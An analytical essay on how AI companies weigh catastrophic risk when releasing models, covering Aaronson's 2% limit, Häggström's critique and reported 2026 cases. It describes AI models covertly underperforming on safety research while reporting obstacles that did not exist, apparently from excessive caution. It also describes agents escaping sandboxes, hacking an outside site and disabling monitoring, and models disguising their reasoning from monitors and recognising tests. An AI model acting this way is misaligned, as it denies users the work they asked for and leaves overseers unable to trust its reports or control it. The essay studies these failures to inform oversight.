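AI companies decide every few weeks whether to release a new model. Most releases replace a model people already use with a somewhat more capable one, so no single decision looks like the launch of a superintelligence. But nobody knows in advance which release will be the first that could go badly wrong for everyone, so a company needs some idea beforehand of how much risk is too much.

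### A limit of 2%

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined his "Faust parameter" as the risk he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought it might be as high as 2%. He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time.

His main reason is curiosity. An AI clever enough to be frightening should also be clever enough to prove theorems that people can't, or to explain quantum gravity and consciousness. He was already pessimistic about war, climate change and the survival of democracy, and wants to see whether AI can help. He also worries that caution can backfire. He thinks the campaigners who made nuclear power slow and expensive in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were saving the world, but instead caused it to burn more coal and oil.

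In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He puts the chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or perhaps higher. The extinction forecast happens to be about the same as his earlier 2%, which he explains was not a forecast, though some readers took it for one. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was well above 2% even before AI.

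On a scale where extinction is 0 and a good outcome is 100, accepting a 2% risk means valuing the world without those answers at 98. But if the world without AI had, say, a 20% chance of catastrophe that a friendly AI would remove, that world would be worth 80 and the formula would permit a 20% risk. Aaronson's 2% is therefore the risk he would accept for knowledge alone. His forecasts give little reason to go higher, because a 2% chance of destroying humanity roughly cancels a 2% chance of saving it.

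In his later post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson admits that the people who warned of doom saw further ahead than he did, and he tells readers to update as he has. That should raise his forecast of doom, but it needn't change the limit on how much risk he would accept. A person whose forecast rises past their limit ought to want the work to stop.

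### Thirty-five releases

Häggström reads the Faust parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk that Aaronson would accept from continued AI development as a whole. In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström warned against allowing a 2% risk for each model. At that rate, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 49%. To keep the total risk at 2% over those 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

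Anthropic and OpenAI together released six flagship models between June and November 2026. At that rate, they would release 35 in about three years.

The 49% figure assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If the 2% instead reflected a single doubt about whether models of this kind turn on people once they are in wide use, the first release would settle it, and the next 34 would add no risk. This is less reassuring when the models change between releases, because we can learn little about a stronger model's aims from one that is too weak to do much harm.

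A risk limit for each release also works badly when the risk rises gradually. Suppose the first release has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe and each later release is 20% riskier than the one before. The thirtieth release still has a risk just under 2%, so a company with a 2% limit would approve all thirty, for a total risk of 11%.

The natural remedy is to limit the total risk from all releases, but several developers decide separately, and each would have its own limit. If three companies each kept their total risk to 2%, everyone would face a combined risk of nearly 6%.

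### Who gave permission?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers for permission to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked for permission from hardly any of the eight billion people whom a dangerous model would put at risk.

It is hard to say what asking the people affected for their consent would involve. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that giving everyone affected by a large engineering project the same right would stop nearly all such projects, while anything less leaves some people unable to opt out. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a leading issue and voters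 understand it. He thinks we have nothing like this.

Aaronson had already answered a version of this complaint. He wrote that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs permission for the printing press, electric power or cars, and asked what right anyone has to take generative AI away now that people have tried it. This is a good reply to objections about ordinary upheaval, such as lost jobs, but not to concerns about extinction, because people could regulate cars after seeing their effects, and nobody would be left to regulate AI after an extinction.

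Consent also affects whose risk limit counts. Aaronson's 2% is the risk he would accept. Someone with no interest in quantum gravity might accept only one in a million, and a company that releases a model with a 1% risk has overruled that person even if its own calculation was sound.

### Tests before release

A company cannot compare its model's risk with a 2% limit unless it can measure that risk. The leading developers instead follow frameworks that mostly measure what a model can do. Häggström describes OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and says Anthropic and Google have similar ones. OpenAI tested each model's abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting on its own. It rated each area from Low to Critical, and the worst of the four ratings determined what the company was allowed to do with the model.

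Häggström makes three objections to relying on tests. First, no finite set of tests can cover everything that users will try, and people were still finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. Second, models may underperform on purpose, as Kaur noted, so the results are trustworthy only if the testers already know that the model won't deceive them. Third, testers have to run a model to test it, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers.

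Events at OpenAI in July 2026, none of which required a public release, support the first and third objections. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, which failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored some access. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly secure test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

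OpenAI concluded that the first episode supports *iterative deployment*, in which a company releases AI in stages and learns from each one. Hugging Face survived that episode, but iterative deployment, like Gans's argument about learning from use, works only if someone survives to learn.

A bad test result is informative even though a deceptive model can make a good result unreliable, so Häggström goes too far in calling testing circular and "therefore, strictly speaking, useless". Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive in internal testing than its predecessors. Tests can therefore stop a launch, but it's much less clear that a model should be released because it passes them.

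### Anthropic's "low" risk

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. It let a limited set of partners use the model for cyber defence. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough.

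The change came from new safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but when a user asks Fable about certain subjects, such as hacking, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company tuned these safeguards strictly enough that they also catch some harmless requests, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". It also says that such models could do profound good, for example by defending critical software and developing new medicines.

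The short delay was sensible because it gave defenders a head start and produced a way to sell the model with less danger of misuse. But the blocks only address what users ask for, not whether the model itself has bad aims, which Anthropic rates separately.

In June that rating was "very low". The summary of the report on the model first said "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to match the main text. In September the rating rose to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The releases continued, so the level of risk that would stop Anthropic must be above "low". A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Over a series of 35 releases, the first would be a 30% risk of catastrophe and the second a 0.035% risk.

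The next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026, again rated "low". Part of the evidence came from more than 1,800 tasks in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer system, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

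The drop from 21% to 3.1% may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic also found that the new models voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised nine tests in ten and never escaped in those, but escaped in 31% of the rest. Its score would be 3.1%, but its escape rate outside tests would be higher than its predecessor's score of 21%. Nobody has shown that this happened. A model might instead be more likely to break out of a sandbox that it believes is only a test. Because the score can't distinguish these possibilities, Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, studies of the model's inner workings and outside testers.

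The outside testers were the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Frontier Design and METR. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of Anthropic's report, the commentator thezvi suspects that METR didn't get to run many tests.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from that model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had shown the reviewers unpublished material. The conclusion may still be true, but by the reasoning Ord and colleagues applied to colliders, a bad argument gives readers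 little reason to change what they believed beforehand. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic had the power to ask for an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2's aims is low, and thinks that Anthropic usually decides well. His complaint is about method. Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement, without having said which result would have changed its mind. It also argues from the previous model, asking only what is different this time. Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly, and its abilities weakened several steps in the safety argument, but Anthropic found that the conclusion still held.

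Even if each such judgement is right, the argument can weaken over successive releases. If it starts with a 99% chance of being sound and loses one percentage point with each release, no single loss looks like a reason to stop, but after ten releases the chance has fallen to 89%.

One dispute was over whether Mythos 5.2 had doubled the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, which is a threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic decided that it had not. The best estimate was a speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations came out at two or more. thezvi argues that nobody could rule out a doubling on those figures. The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

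If the 32 in 100 is read as a probability, it is neither low enough for Anthropic to show that it was below the threshold nor high enough for a critic to show that it was above, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their case.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", as Transformer reports. A simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company provided evidence for the claim about alignment. Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

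Other results went the opposite way. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and OpenAI's monitors check it for signs of trouble. This monitoring is useful only if the model can't easily disguise what it writes. The table gives two results from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The second comes from tests by AISI in which no real system was at risk.

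| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Completes a simulated attack on outsiders that its task did not permit | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went past them. It did this much less often when AISI told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds. That may reassure a careful customer, but a company can't count on every user to write such a list.

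OpenAI acknowledged that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It stressed that most of the evidence for this came from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" and that the company's methods might not remain sufficient.

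Each company therefore released a model that scored better than its last one on tests of behaviour, while reporting that such evidence had become harder to trust. OpenAI had also accepted some delays. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused part of Astra's training for two weeks, and it held back some larger training runs for later versions until August 28, when stricter security requirements were in place.

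By November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top of its scale, and "High" for the ability to improve AI, a rating no model it had released to the public had received before. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. OpenAI released it with its strongest safeguards so far. The company evidently now treats a "Critical" rating as a reason to add safeguards, though most people would take the word to mean something more serious.

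### A model that quietly did less safety research

OpenAI's November 2026 study *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* gives the clearest measure so far of what monitors miss. OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra did strangely poor work on safety projects. It dropped working solutions, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project on detecting sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

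To test this, OpenAI used pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documents, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking list in the capability version and about 10% in the safety version. Sol showed essentially no difference. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitors had not flagged anything as misaligned in most of the original sessions. People found the problem because their work wasn't getting done.

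In *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures that explain why the monitors struggled so much. OpenAI removed one kind of session at a time and measured the gap again.

| Sessions left in the comparison | Gap between the two versions |
| --- | --- |
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a written decision to hold back help | 4.7 points |
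| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked for a written decision to hold back would have accounted for only 0.3 of the 5 points that remained after the open refusals, while one that flagged any ethical doubt would have accounted for most of them. But in everyday use at OpenAI, Astra expressed such doubts in 7.9% of safety requests, and a person would have to check each one to find the few that mattered.

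Astra's motive may be fairly innocent. A lot of safety research looks like misbehaviour, since it involves training models to evade monitors or writing attacks, and OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its release, though it can't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

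Companies increasingly use AI to do the research they rely on to judge whether AI is safe. If the AI does less of this work than it could and doesn't report it, its motive matters less for a release decision than the failure to report. Assuming the number of flaws found is proportional to the work done, a team that does three-eighths less work finds 10 flaws instead of 16, and the model it is testing looks safer than it is.

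Given the study, a company should also give less weight to monitoring that finds no problems. Suppose monitoring supports a 99.9% chance that a release is safe, but there is a 5% chance that the monitors miss the kind of behaviour that matters, in which case the company would put the chance of safety at 90%. The company should then be about 99.4% confident that the release is safe, which leaves a risk of about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% implied by the monitoring alone.

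OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20, two weeks before it released Astra, but did not publish the study until two months after the release. The company may not have understood the problem at first, and it deserves credit for publishing at all. But customers who used Astra for safety work that autumn had no warning that the model might be holding back.

### Why release a model you have doubts about?

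AI companies release models even though their leaders know about the risk. Häggström points out that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk from AI at 10% to 25%. The lower figure is five times Aaronson's limit.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people would deploy an AI with bad aims. The AI may deceive them. They may also know about the danger and deploy it anyway, because they collect the profits while most of the possible harm falls on others, or because a rival might deploy one first.

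Private and public stakes can differ enormously. Suppose waiting six months would remove the risk from a model but lose the world 0.1% of its potential value. Waiting is better for the world if the risk is above 0.1%. Now suppose the same delay would let a rival take the company's customers and halve its value. Owners who cared about nothing else would release the model at any risk below 50%. Real owners also want to stay alive, so their threshold must be much lower, but it would have to be 500 times lower to match the public's.

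Astra launched under this kind of pressure. Bensinger describes OpenAI as scrambling to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, while Anthropic prepared to go public.

Häggström lists four motives that drive AI developers: the belief that somebody else will do it anyway, the belief that it is better if they do it themselves, a macho confidence that they will solve the problems in time, and ordinary commercial incentives. The second motive recurs in the founding of AI companies. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind with it, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the one before, but the result is a race among four companies where there had been one company.

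Häggström adds that explaining such behaviour doesn't excuse it. A bad baseline can justify a risky release, as it did in Legg's argument, but these companies are a large part of each other's baseline. Häggström wants strong regulation, first in the United States and then by international agreement.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. US legislative proposals differ widely on who would bear that burden. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 survey of proposals in Congress, describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic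 risk. Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026, and Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override some state laws.

The two rules should lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but they differ when it isn't. Suppose a release is worth making only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%, and the best available evidence puts that risk between 0.1% and 10%. A regulator that required the company to prove the model safe enough would refuse the release, while a court would allow it because the government couldn't show that catastrophe was imminent.

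Either rule will sometimes be wrong. On the usual scale, a 1% risk limit means that waiting is worth 99, so blocking a perfectly safe model loses 1 point. Releasing a model whose true risk is 10% has an expected value of 90, which is 9 points less than waiting. Approval before release is therefore the better rule unless it wrongly blocks more than nine safe models for every such dangerous one it stops.

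Aaronson complains that regulators kept demanding more safety from nuclear plants until the plants could no longer compete, which left everyone with pollution from coal. An approval rule for AI could be abused in the same way, especially if it applied to models too weak to threaten anyone.

Two features of AI still favour putting the burden on the developer. First, the developer has the model, the logs and the unpublished tests, so a government that had to prove its case in court would depend on evidence its opponent controls. Even METR could review Anthropic's February report properly only because Anthropic chose to share material. Second, if an AI behaves well until it has enough power, nobody can point to an "imminent" danger beforehand.

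A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of who had the burden of proof, because the agents involved were still in testing.
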